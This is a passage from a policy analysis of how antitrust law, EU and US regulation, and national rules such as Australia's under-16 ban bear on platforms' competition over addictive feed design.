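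More than a year and a half later, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports that X had failed to show harm of a kind that antitrust law covers. X has appealed. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, argues that the judge confused whether X's losses were of a kind it could sue over with whether the alleged boycott had harmed competition. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, cites *Professional Engineers* to argue on X's side that companies which jointly set terms through a trade association harm the business they deal with.

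The government has had more success. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding, partly through GARM, on a common minimum standard for "brand safety". Websites that fell below it because of alleged misinformation risked losing their advertising. The agencies settled under court-approved orders that bar them from agreeing on such standards. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with a fourth agency, Havas, and the rival groups Omnicom and IPG are also under an order.

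Settlements do not establish that the agencies broke the law, and GARM's standards concerned where ads appeared, not how platforms ranked posts. But the FTC objected to both the loss of competition and the effect on political speech. It could raise both objections to an agreement between platforms to demote hostile or sensational posts, and those platforms would be direct competitors.

### Exemptions in Europe

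European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union exempts some that do more good than harm. To qualify, an agreement must improve products or bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only the restrictions needed to achieve it, and leave the companies competing in a substantial part of the market.

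In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to allow washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. Buyers would pay more for some machines but save on electricity. Outsiders can see whether a platform has infinite scroll, so an agreement to remove it would resemble the washing-machine agreement more than an agreement about ranking would.

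To qualify, the platforms would need evidence that users benefit and that no company could achieve the same result alone. The second requirement is close to the central claim in this debate. For a chronological feed, they could point to experiments in which users spent much less time on the platform. For quality signals or fewer notifications, Facebook's long tests suggest that a company can sometimes act alone without losing engagement, which would make an agreement harder to justify. Since 2004, companies have also had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, so they would bear the risk of being wrong.

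### Asking for a rule together

US companies can lobby jointly for a law with much less risk than they would take by making a private agreement. The Supreme Court held in 1961, in a dispute between railways and truckers, that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence legislation, though later cases made an exception for sham campaigns. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) explained that the National Association of Broadcasters and its members could still campaign together for laws or regulations. Each broadcaster could also set its own advertising limits, but broadcasters could not agree on those limits privately. Platforms that lobbied for a cap would take a similar risk if they also agreed to follow it before it became law.

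Antitrust law only partly explains the lack of a common cap. A company that says its rivals prevent it from changing its feed can lawfully join them in asking the government for a specific limit on all of them. A general call for regulation, like Facebook's in 2021, is weaker evidence that a company wants such a limit, because it does not commit the company to one that would reduce engagement.

### Pledges and ratings

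Existing voluntary schemes require much less than a common cap. In June 2023 the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital launched the Inspired Internet Pledge, which it had written with Pinterest. The three principles in Pinterest's *The Inspired Internet Pledge* (2023) commit signatories to learning which content and activities go with well-being, listening to people who have experienced harm online, and sharing what they learn. Each company then writes its own list of specific actions, which the Lab publishes.

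Pinterest was the first to sign the Inspired Internet Pledge. By that October, the only other social media platform to have signed was WeAre8, a small app, according to Mediaweek's *WeAre8 signs Inspired Internet Pledge on World Mental Health Day*. After a year, the Digital Wellness Lab's *Inspired Internet Pledge* page counted 34 signatories and advisers, not all of them platforms. The page described their activities and invited members to email anything it had missed, so it seems to have relied on self-reporting. Each company chooses its own commitments, so it can keep all of them without giving up any engagement.

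The Media Leader's *Pinterest stakes its business on solving mental health crisis* reports that Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, urged advertisers not to spend money with the company if it failed to deliver on its promise of a healthier platform. An advertiser can withhold its spending on its own, but if several agreed to do so together, they could face the kind of lawsuit that X brought over GARM.

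A newer scheme includes outside checks and has attracted larger companies. In February 2026 Meta, TikTok and Snap agreed to let an independent panel rate how well they protect teenagers' mental health, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok and others agree to teen safety ratings* (2026). Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system* also lists YouTube. The Mental Health Coalition, a group of charities and other organisations, runs the scheme, which has about two dozen standards. The scheme's developer told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the technology industry had not funded the work, though Engadget notes that the coalition has worked extensively with Meta in the past.

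The panel considers whether a platform makes teenagers take breaks and lets them turn off endless scrolling, according to the Daily Herald's *Under growing pressure, the biggest social networks agree to be rated*. Companies with high ratings get a blue shield badge, much like the NAB's seal. Outsiders can see both features, so they are easier to check than ranking. But a platform can let users turn off endless scrolling and still leave it on by default, and few users change default settings. A company that finds the standards too costly can also accept a poor rating or leave the scheme.

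## Laws that put the same limit on every large platform

A law can bind every large platform, whether or not the companies agree, and without the antitrust risk of a private deal. A regulator can also demand internal data that a rival would never see. But laws differ in how much they change the competition for attention. A ban stops companies from using a feature, an opt-in rule keeps it off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out rule leaves it on until the user turns it off.

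| Law | Users covered | What platforms must do | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, feed choice | Everyone in the EU | Offer a feed without profiling | Option | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, systemic risks | Everyone in the EU | Assess and reduce the risks of their own design | Decided case by case | In force, with no final decision on TikTok's feed |
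| EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers in the EU | Let users switch off autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features | Option | Proposed in November 2026 |
| California SB 976 | Under-18s | Get a parent's consent before showing a personalised feed | Default that a parent can change | Passed in 2024, under challenge in court |
| California's 2026 law | Under-16s | Stop showing recommended feeds and autoplay | Ban | Signed in September 2026 |
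| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | Get a parent's consent before showing a personalised feed | Default that a parent can change | Passed in 2024, takes effect 180 days after the state issues final rules |

### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X, Snapchat and Pinterest. Article 38 requires each of them to offer at least one version of its feed that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. The European Commission enforces the rule using yearly independent audits and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

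A feed can satisfy Article 38 and still rank by engagement. TikTok's Article 38 feed shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, so it relies on other people's engagement instead of the viewer's own. Clickbait could do well in such a feed. But ranking posts by how worthwhile a particular user would find them would usually count as profiling, because predicting this also uses personal data.

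Companies can also make the option hard to use. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this broke the DSA, which also bans designs that manipulate users' choices. It ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for delay, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands, and Meta said it would appeal.

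Few people may use even a lasting opt-out, as happened with Twitter's before the DSA. Prompts and more visible buttons might raise the number. According to *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026), Australia was consulting in September 2026 on making platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. With a prompt, users can decide without searching for the setting, but many may still dismiss the prompt.

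### The case against TikTok

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' well-being (Article 34), and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them (Article 35). Neither article mentions infinite scroll or sets a limit on ranking by engagement. Companies learn exactly what they must change only when the Commission examines their services.

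In February 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Two years later, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced a preliminary finding on the app's design, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents.

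The Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommendation system, and adding effective screen breaks, including at night. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission added a finding about "rabbit holes", in which TikTok shows people more and more of a subject they have shown interest in. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

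The November announcement was another preliminary finding, although some headlines presented it as an order to change the feed. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

Regulators also have trouble checking a ranking system, even though they have far more access than competitors do. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos that are acceptable individually but could do harm through repetition. TikTok does not say in the report how much repetition the models allow. It rated the remaining risk as medium, citing the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models apply to videos that do not break the rules,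 so the number of removals does not show whether users still get several videos in a row on the same sad theme.

The Commission had reached no final decision on TikTok's feed more than two and a half years after opening the case. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the part of the case about advertising transparency ended in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts the November finding as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok. It says there have been no far-reaching consequences so far and argues that the Commission could already step in.

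Slow enforcement can make it worthwhile for a company to wait for a decision from the Commission before complying. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, and a milder feed would cut that part by 10%. Complying would cost it 2% of its worldwide revenue a year, so three years of delay would save it 6% of a year's revenue, as much as the maximum fine. After a decision, the Commission can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, so ignoring the decision would cost this company more than complying.

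### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission formally proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and apply to businesses generally, not only the largest platforms. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The EU KIDS Act would also set minimum ages for social media accounts.

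Consumer law was written mainly for purchases, but most people pay nothing to use a feed. The proposal therefore treats the choice to continue using a service as a "transactional decision". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this as a useful clarification. Regulators could then act against practices that take up people's time without charging them money.

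Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and "streaks", which reward people for using an app day after day. It also covers some interactions with AI systems. Companies would mostly only have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.

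Domínguez de Olazábal advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi). EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposed that features designed to take up people's time or money should be off by default until a user explicitly chooses them. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred such an opt-in. This figure doesn't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and it excludes those who opposed EU action.

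Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of Europe's cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the law. The proposal would partly guard against this by banning deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Another article would ban any design that undermines the new duties. These rules would make the switch easier to use, but using it would still be optional.

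In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates the benefit to consumers at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time. A Chinese news report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), gives two more figures from the assessment, €88.4 billion in financial losses avoided between 2025 and 2035 and €678 million a year in continuing costs to businesses. These figures cover the whole act, including its rules on misleading interfaces and influencers, so they do not show what an off switch for infinite scroll would be worth. The compliance cost estimate may also leave out some of the revenue platforms would lose if people used the switches.

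The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to all such laws. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a law against "excessive" use could equally apply to books or television. Its concern about definitions is serious, because companies need to know which features the law covers. But the economic case for a limit does not depend on a clinical diagnosis, because neither Ichihashi and Kim's definition of addictiveness nor the evidence of weak self-control among ordinary users relies on one.

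National authorities would enforce the act, and the Commission could take on the most widespread breaches itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after it enters into force, so it is unlikely to bind any company before 2028.

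### Feeds for minors in California and New York

The American laws are stricter but cover only minors. California's SB 976 bars platforms from using under-18s' personal data to recommend other people's posts in a feed, unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow and search for others. At first the rule applied only when a platform knew a user was a minor. From January 2027, platforms must also take reasonable steps to establish users' ages. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

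New York's SAFE for Kids Act has a similar rule on feeds, and also requires a parent's consent for notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation. Except as the law requires, companies may not give minors a worse service or charge them more because they cannot have a personalised feed. Otherwise a company could make the version without one so unpleasant that teenagers pressed their parents to consent. The attorney general published draft rules in September 2025 on matters such as how platforms should check ages.

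California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bans "addictive features" for users under 16. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Ban On 'Addictive' Social Media Features* (2026) reports that these include recommended posts and videos that play automatically. SB 976 lets a parent turn the personalised feed back on, but the new law removes that choice for users under 16.

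Like Article 38 of the DSA, the rules on feeds in SB 976 and the New York act depend on whether a feed uses personal data, not on whether it optimises for engagement. They therefore leave open a cruder kind of engagement ranking, in which a platform shows every teenager the same list of the most-shared posts. A platform could also rank posts by quality signals that do not depend on the viewer. But it could not rank them by how worthwhile it expected a particular teenager to find them, even if that teenager would benefit.

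A regulator can check whether a feed uses personal data more easily than whether it optimises for engagement, because an auditor can create two accounts with different histories and compare their feeds.

### The free-speech dispute

In the United States, companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. They argue that choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing, and that a state cannot tell them how to edit.

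The Supreme Court partly accepted this view in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated a feed as expressive when a platform uses its own standards to decide which posts to include and promote. But it left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do online, as pure engagement ranking roughly does. Real feeds combine predictions of engagement with rules against spam, hostility and misinformation, so the answer may depend on how a company's system works.

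The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, followed this reasoning in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had asked it to block SB 976 for all its members. The court refused to block the rule on personalised feeds, partly because members' feeds differ and each company would have to show that its own was expressive. But it blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta and other companies then brought their own cases.

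The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that SB 976 also violates teenagers' rights. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (2026), Aaron Mackey writes that young people have a right to receive speech as well as express it, and that recommendations help them find it. SB 976 requires a parent's permission before a platform can recommend other users' posts to them. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation made this argument to the Ninth Circuit in *Meta v. Bonta*.

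This objection is strongest for teenagers who don't yet know whom to follow. Recommendations may help a teenager with an unusual illness, or with parents who disapprove of their interests, find people a search would not turn up. Parental consent is little help to a teenager who is afraid to ask. The law applies to recommendations in general, so it removes these along with the ones that keep people scrolling late at night.

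California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the court in October 2026 that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). This presents SB 976 as a limit on how a product works rather than on what anyone may say. The law's text gives that view some support, because it names no subject or opinion and lets teenagers search for any post.

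The evidence of harm from feeds is weaker than Bonta's statement suggests. The deactivation experiment, for example, measured the effect of leaving an app, not of using it with a milder feed. If judges want proof that personalised ranking itself harms teenagers, and that a narrower rule would not work, the state may struggle to provide it. A rule against autoplay alone would probably raise fewer objections, because it would leave every recommendation in place.

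The lawsuits also bear on whether competition stops companies from giving up personalised feeds. Meta is suing to block a law that would apply to its rivals too. A company that wanted to give up these feeds for teenagers, but feared losing those users to rivals, should welcome such a law. Meta has other reasons to object, such as the cost of checking ages and the risk that courts would allow broader limits on its editing. But its opposition fits the view that platforms expect to lose from a joint change, at least one this strict.

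### How bans, defaults and options affect the race

The three kinds of rule differ mainly in how many users end up with the milder feed. Facebook's 2020 experiment, in which a chronological feed cut time spent by 21%, gives a rough idea of how much each rule would reduce use of a platform. Twitter's figures suggest that between 1% and 10% of users would choose the milder feed if it were optional. Meta's test of hidden like counts suggests that about 35% might keep it if it were the default, though people may feel more strongly about their feed than about like counts.

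The last column of the table uses the earlier two-platform example, in which a company that gives up addictive features alone loses 0.084 of each user's attention. A rule reduces this loss only for users who have the milder feed on both platforms, because neither company can then use addictive features to win their time.

| Rule on both platforms | Users with the milder feed | Fall in average time | Attention lost by a company that holds back for all its users |
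|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.084 |
| Option that few take | 1% | 0.2% | 0.083 |
| Option that more take | 10% | 2.1% | 0.076 |
| Default | 35% | 7.4% | 0.055 |
| Ban | 100% | 21% | 0 |

The time and attention figures come from different sources and are not comparable. The fall in time also excludes any minutes the platform would regain from rivals once they had changed too.

When a law only requires platforms to offer an opt-out, nearly all users stay on the engagement-optimised feed that companies compete over. A company that goes further than the law requires therefore loses almost as much as it would have without the law. The opt-out helps the people who use it but hardly changes the incentives behind everyone else's feed.

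The model by Banchio and colleagues suggests how an off switch could even make the feed worse for those who leave it on. In their example, 10% of users are rational, meaning that they take harm into account. A platform with no competitor then keeps the harmful share of its feed at 70% and gets 7.4 units of time from each user.

Suppose a law makes the platform offer a harmless version alongside its main feed, a case the paper does not cover. Rational users switch to the harmless version and spend 6 units of time there. The platform no longer has to keep the main feed tolerable for them, so it can raise the harmful share to 1 and get 8 units from each naive user. Its average time per user rises to 7.8 units (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6). Rational users are much better off, but the value of the feed to naive users falls from about 0 to −4.

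This result is only an illustration, since real users don't divide so neatly and a platform might lose advertisers if it made its main feed much worse. But it shows why an option to leave the main feed works better alongside a limit on that feed. Without that limit, the users most likely to object are also the first to leave the feed that everyone else still sees.

Requiring every platform to turn a feature off by default protects people who never open the settings, and it treats rivals alike for as long as users keep the default. But companies would then compete to persuade users to switch the feature back on, because those who did would spend more time on the platform. The proposed European ban on repeated requests would therefore matter even more under a default than under an option to turn the feature off. A platform could still make the milder feed dull enough that people looked for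 the switch themselves, which New York's rule against providing a worse service is meant to address.

When a law bans a feature on every large platform, dropping it no longer puts a company at a disadvantage, because no rival may offer it either. A ban also overrides the choice of people who want the feature, and many adults value personalised feeds. Bans on infinite scroll and autoplay are easier to justify and enforce, because every post remains available and outsiders can check compliance. Companies would still compete through ranking and notifications, and might put more effort into both.

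The American bans and defaults cover only minors, which avoids much of this cost but leaves the competition for adults' time unchanged. Meta earns little from teenagers, so its immediate loss would be small, though it might end up with fewer long-term users.

### Acting against one company at a time

The systemic-risk rules in the DSA apply equally to all the largest platforms, but the Commission enforces them through separate cases. If it orders TikTok to disable infinite scroll while Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts keep it, TikTok is in much the same position as a company that gave it up voluntarily. As in the two-platform example, its rivals could take even more of its users' time by making their apps more addictive. The three apps are now so alike that users can easily switch between them.

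How much this matters depends on how soon rivals face the same demand. The Commission opened a case against Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, partly over the risk that their design encourages compulsive use. Isola notes that the findings against TikTok also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. If those companies expect the same order within months, they have little to gain from keeping the feature and may change early to avoid a fine. If they expect years of proceedings, they can take some of TikTok's users in the meantime, and those users may stay out of habit.

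The prospect of going first also gives TikTok more reason to fight the case, which delays the decision that would put pressure on the others. The Commission could reduce this problem by deciding similar cases together, or by giving TikTok a deadline that falls after the decisions on its rivals. It could also set out in advance what it expects of every platform.

The DSA requires platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do so. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, these include adapting recommendation systems to reduce exposure to harmful content. The guidelines give every company the same information at the same time, but they are not binding, so a company that follows them early can still lose users'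 time to one that waits. The Digital Fairness Act would set a single starting date for all companies, but in its present form it would mostly require them to provide a switch.

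## What happens when a rule stops at a border or leaves some rivals out

The Digital Fairness Act would apply only in the European Union, and California's law applies only in California, but the platforms operate almost everywhere. If a company that complied in one place lost users to rivals elsewhere that the rule didn't cover, such a rule would not remove the disadvantage of acting first. Whether the company would lose users this way depends on which apps compete for the same person's time.

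### Why one country may be enough

A teenager in Sydney chooses among the apps that work in Sydney. How TikTok ranks videos in Brazil has almost no effect on how long she spends on Instagram. When India banned TikTok, Facebook's and Instagram's gains there came from Indians. So if a country puts the same limit on every app its residents use, none of those apps can win local users by ignoring it.

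Suppose the two platforms in the earlier example operate in two countries, and one country bans the addictive version. In that country, each platform gets 0.5 of a user's attention, as it does whenever both hold back. In the other country, both stay addictive and also get 0.5 each. These results hold whether the country with the ban has 1% of the world's users or half of them.

The argument depends on companies running different versions of their feeds in different countries, which they can do because they already adapt ads and moderation to local law. It also depends on companies staying in the countries that regulate them. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. A company might similarly withdraw a feature, or a whole app, from a country that brings in little revenue.

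### What still crosses the border

Creators often work for audiences in many countries. Suppose a misleading thumbnail brings a creator 10% more views under engagement ranking but 30% fewer in a country whose rules discourage it. A creator with 5% of their audience in that country still gains about 8% overall (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30). The thumbnail stops increasing total views only when the country makes up a quarter of the audience. A rule in Denmark might therefore improve videos in Danish before those in English.

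Companies also share engineering and data across borders. If a company judges ranking changes by their effect on users worldwide, it may give little attention to the version for one small country. It can also keep training its models on data from its engagement-optimised feed elsewhere, which a start-up operating only in the regulated country doesn't have. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, data helps protect an established platform, so a national rule could favour global companies over local ones.

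Investors compare companies by their worldwide results. If a European rule cut every platform's European revenue by 10%, a company that earned 30% of its revenue there would lose 3% of its total revenue, and one that earned 10% there would lose 1%. The first would look weaker even though it had lost no users to the second. Nobody seems to have measured how much these effects matter for a rule about feeds.

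Users can get around a national rule with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a phone appear to be in another country. They have less reason to do this for a livelier feed than to recover a lost account.

### When a company takes a local change worldwide

A company is likely to extend a local change when running two versions would cost more than the revenue it would lose by using the milder one everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies that find it easier to follow one standard.

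In August 2021, a few weeks before Britain began enforcing a design code for children's data, YouTube announced that it would turn autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17, in Britain and elsewhere. The timing suggests that the code influenced the decision, though American politicians were also pressing YouTube over children's safety. The change affected only minors, who could turn autoplay back on, so it probably cost YouTube little.

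Meta limited a larger change to Europe. To comply with the Digital Services Act in August 2023, it let users there see Reels and search results without its personalised ranking. A second version of software is fairly cheap to make, and people spend so much time on recommended videos that offering the option worldwide could have been expensive. Companies will therefore probably apply the rules that reduce engagement most only where they are legally required.

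### Rivals inside the border

Apps that a country's rule leaves out matter more to the local-market argument than differences between countries' rules, because local users can switch to those apps. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms. Other laws cover "social media", a term that may exclude games, messaging and AI chatbots.

The payment experiment suggests how much such gaps would matter. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat together took 45% of the time that left Instagram, so a rule for large social platforms would cover most of the apps that gained. But Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat took only 19% of the time that left Facebook. Games took 14.5%, slightly more than YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat combined. An exemption for games would therefore matter much more to Facebook than to Instagram.

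A size threshold spares small companies the cost of audits, and a small app can draw only a little of users' time away from each large one. But an exempt app could grow quickly by offering the engagement-optimised feed that the others have given up, as the newcomer did in the earlier example based on Schelling's work. It would eventually cross the threshold, but by then users might have formed the habit of using it.

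### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia is the best test so far of a rule that covers one country and only some apps. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies there have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety, the online safety regulator, judged that the law covered Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. The ban shows how well one country can enforce a rule on its own residents, and which other apps they turn to. It cannot show how users would respond to a feed less optimised for engagement, because it closes accounts without changing anyone's feed.

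Companies closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). Australia has only 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account. Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* reports that the companies had removed another 310,000 by the end of March. Meta (2026) counted more than 750,000 removals on Facebook and Instagram by 30 June. Its total had reached 1,536,000 by December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). About half of Meta's removals therefore came after the first six months.

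These totals are weak evidence of how many children left. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a covered platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
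| Used Reddit (covered) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Pinterest (not covered) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used BeReal (not covered) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |

About 13% of the children had an account before the ban and none afterwards, but most of them still used the platforms without one. Only 3% went from having an account to using no covered platform. Children also reported using social media as often as before.

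Few of them needed a VPN. Among children who still had accounts, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7.4% said they had used a VPN to get around the restriction. That share could rise if platforms checked ages more thoroughly, so VPNs could still weaken a well-enforced rule.

The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) also uses eSafety's research but gives a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. These figures may come from parents. If so, they probably overstate the fall, because parents had become less aware of their children's use. In the later survey, a third of parents whose children used social media did not know about it, up from 23%.

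Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes an independent study, led by the University of Newcastle, that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and also found little change. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or other people's. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use would also have risen in the younger groups without the ban, the before-and-after figures somewhat understate its effect.

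### Which uncovered apps grew

Pinterest and BeReal gained users, as one would expect if children moved to apps outside the ban. But Reddit, which the ban covered, also gained users. The survey had no comparison group, so some of these changes may be due to ordinary shifts in fashion or to the season. Girls messaged more but used social media as often as before, so messaging seems to have added to their social media use more than it replaced it.

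Internal eSafety papers show that downloads of many of the smaller apps children rushed to in December, including Yope, Coverstar and Zigazoo, soon fell, while downloads of Pinterest and Roblox grew over the month. Download figures do not show users' ages or how much they use an app. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) cites a commercial survey that found under-16s moving to YouTube Kids and Discord. The regulator's data give this little support, since use of YouTube Kids hardly changed and Discord's downloads fell during December.

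eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots. Chatbots might still attract people from a restricted feed, but the ban was too weak to test this, because so few children stopped using the covered platforms.

Australia's social media ban for children partly addresses the problem of new rivals because it defines the services it covers by type instead of setting a minimum size. Companies must assess whether they are covered. Bluesky and Lemon8, a photo and video app from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, decided that they were. ByteDance put its video editor, CapCut, outside the ban. Reddit told the High Court in November that it did not belong in the same category as the other platforms (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

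Uneven enforcement can also bring back the disadvantage of going first. A company that checks ages carefully loses teenagers to one that does not, even though the same law applies to both. In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, the regulator eSafety raised concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To obtain a penalty, eSafety says it must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, considering which steps were available and what they would have cost. Finding children with accounts is not enough. Its investigations were still open in July 2026.

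Even so, the ban may have weakened the trap among users. The share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These changes are small, but they would make it easier for a child to stay off an app if Bursztyn and colleagues are right about how the trap works.

### Proposals in Britain, France and the Netherlands

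The British government plans a similar ban for under-16s. According to 张, Parliament could pass it by the end of 2026 at the earliest, and it could take effect in spring 2027. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council halted it over free expression, privacy and how platforms would check ages. Neither plan would limit the competition for adults' attention.

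On 2 November 2026 the Dutch MP Barbara Kathmann proposed a law against addictive features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and manipulative algorithms. It would apply to all online services, including games, dating apps and streaming, according to Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes law banning 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026). Users would then have far fewer exempt services to switch to. A rule this broad is also harder to write, because it has to cover features as different as playing the next episode of a series and playing an endless run of strangers' videos.

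The Dutch plan may also not apply to platforms based elsewhere in the EU. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose general obligations on online services based in another member state, and many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. If a Dutch law could bind only companies based in the Netherlands, it would put them at a disadvantage against the platforms it was meant to restrain. An EU-wide rule would avoid this.

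Norway, which is outside the EU, is planning an age law that could cover some games and messaging apps. According to a summary on the page of EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), the government expects TikTok, Roblox and Snapchat to fall under the law "as designed today". That wording suggests a company could avoid the age limit by changing its design, which would give it a reason to drop addictive features.

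### China's rules for domestic platforms

China comes closest to a market where one state's rules bind every rival. It blocks most large foreign social networks, so its residents choose mainly among domestic apps under the same regulator. Rules in force since March 2022 require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction. But the ban on addictive algorithms sets no measurable limit, and Chinese video apps still choose videos by predicted interest.

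The rules for minors are more specific. Video apps offer a "Youth Mode" with selected content and time limits. In 2021 Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, made the mode compulsory for users it had verified as under 14 and limited them to 40 minutes a day.

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) tested Youth Mode on Douyin and its rival Kwai. With the mode on, the researchers collected 5,863 videos on Douyin and 2,688 on Kwai, and classed none as potentially harmful to teenagers. But in their survey of 683 adolescents, only 41.5% of those aged 12 and 13 used the mode, and 30.6% of those aged 16 and 17. During holidays, between a third and two-fifths of older teenagers watched videos for more than two hours a day.

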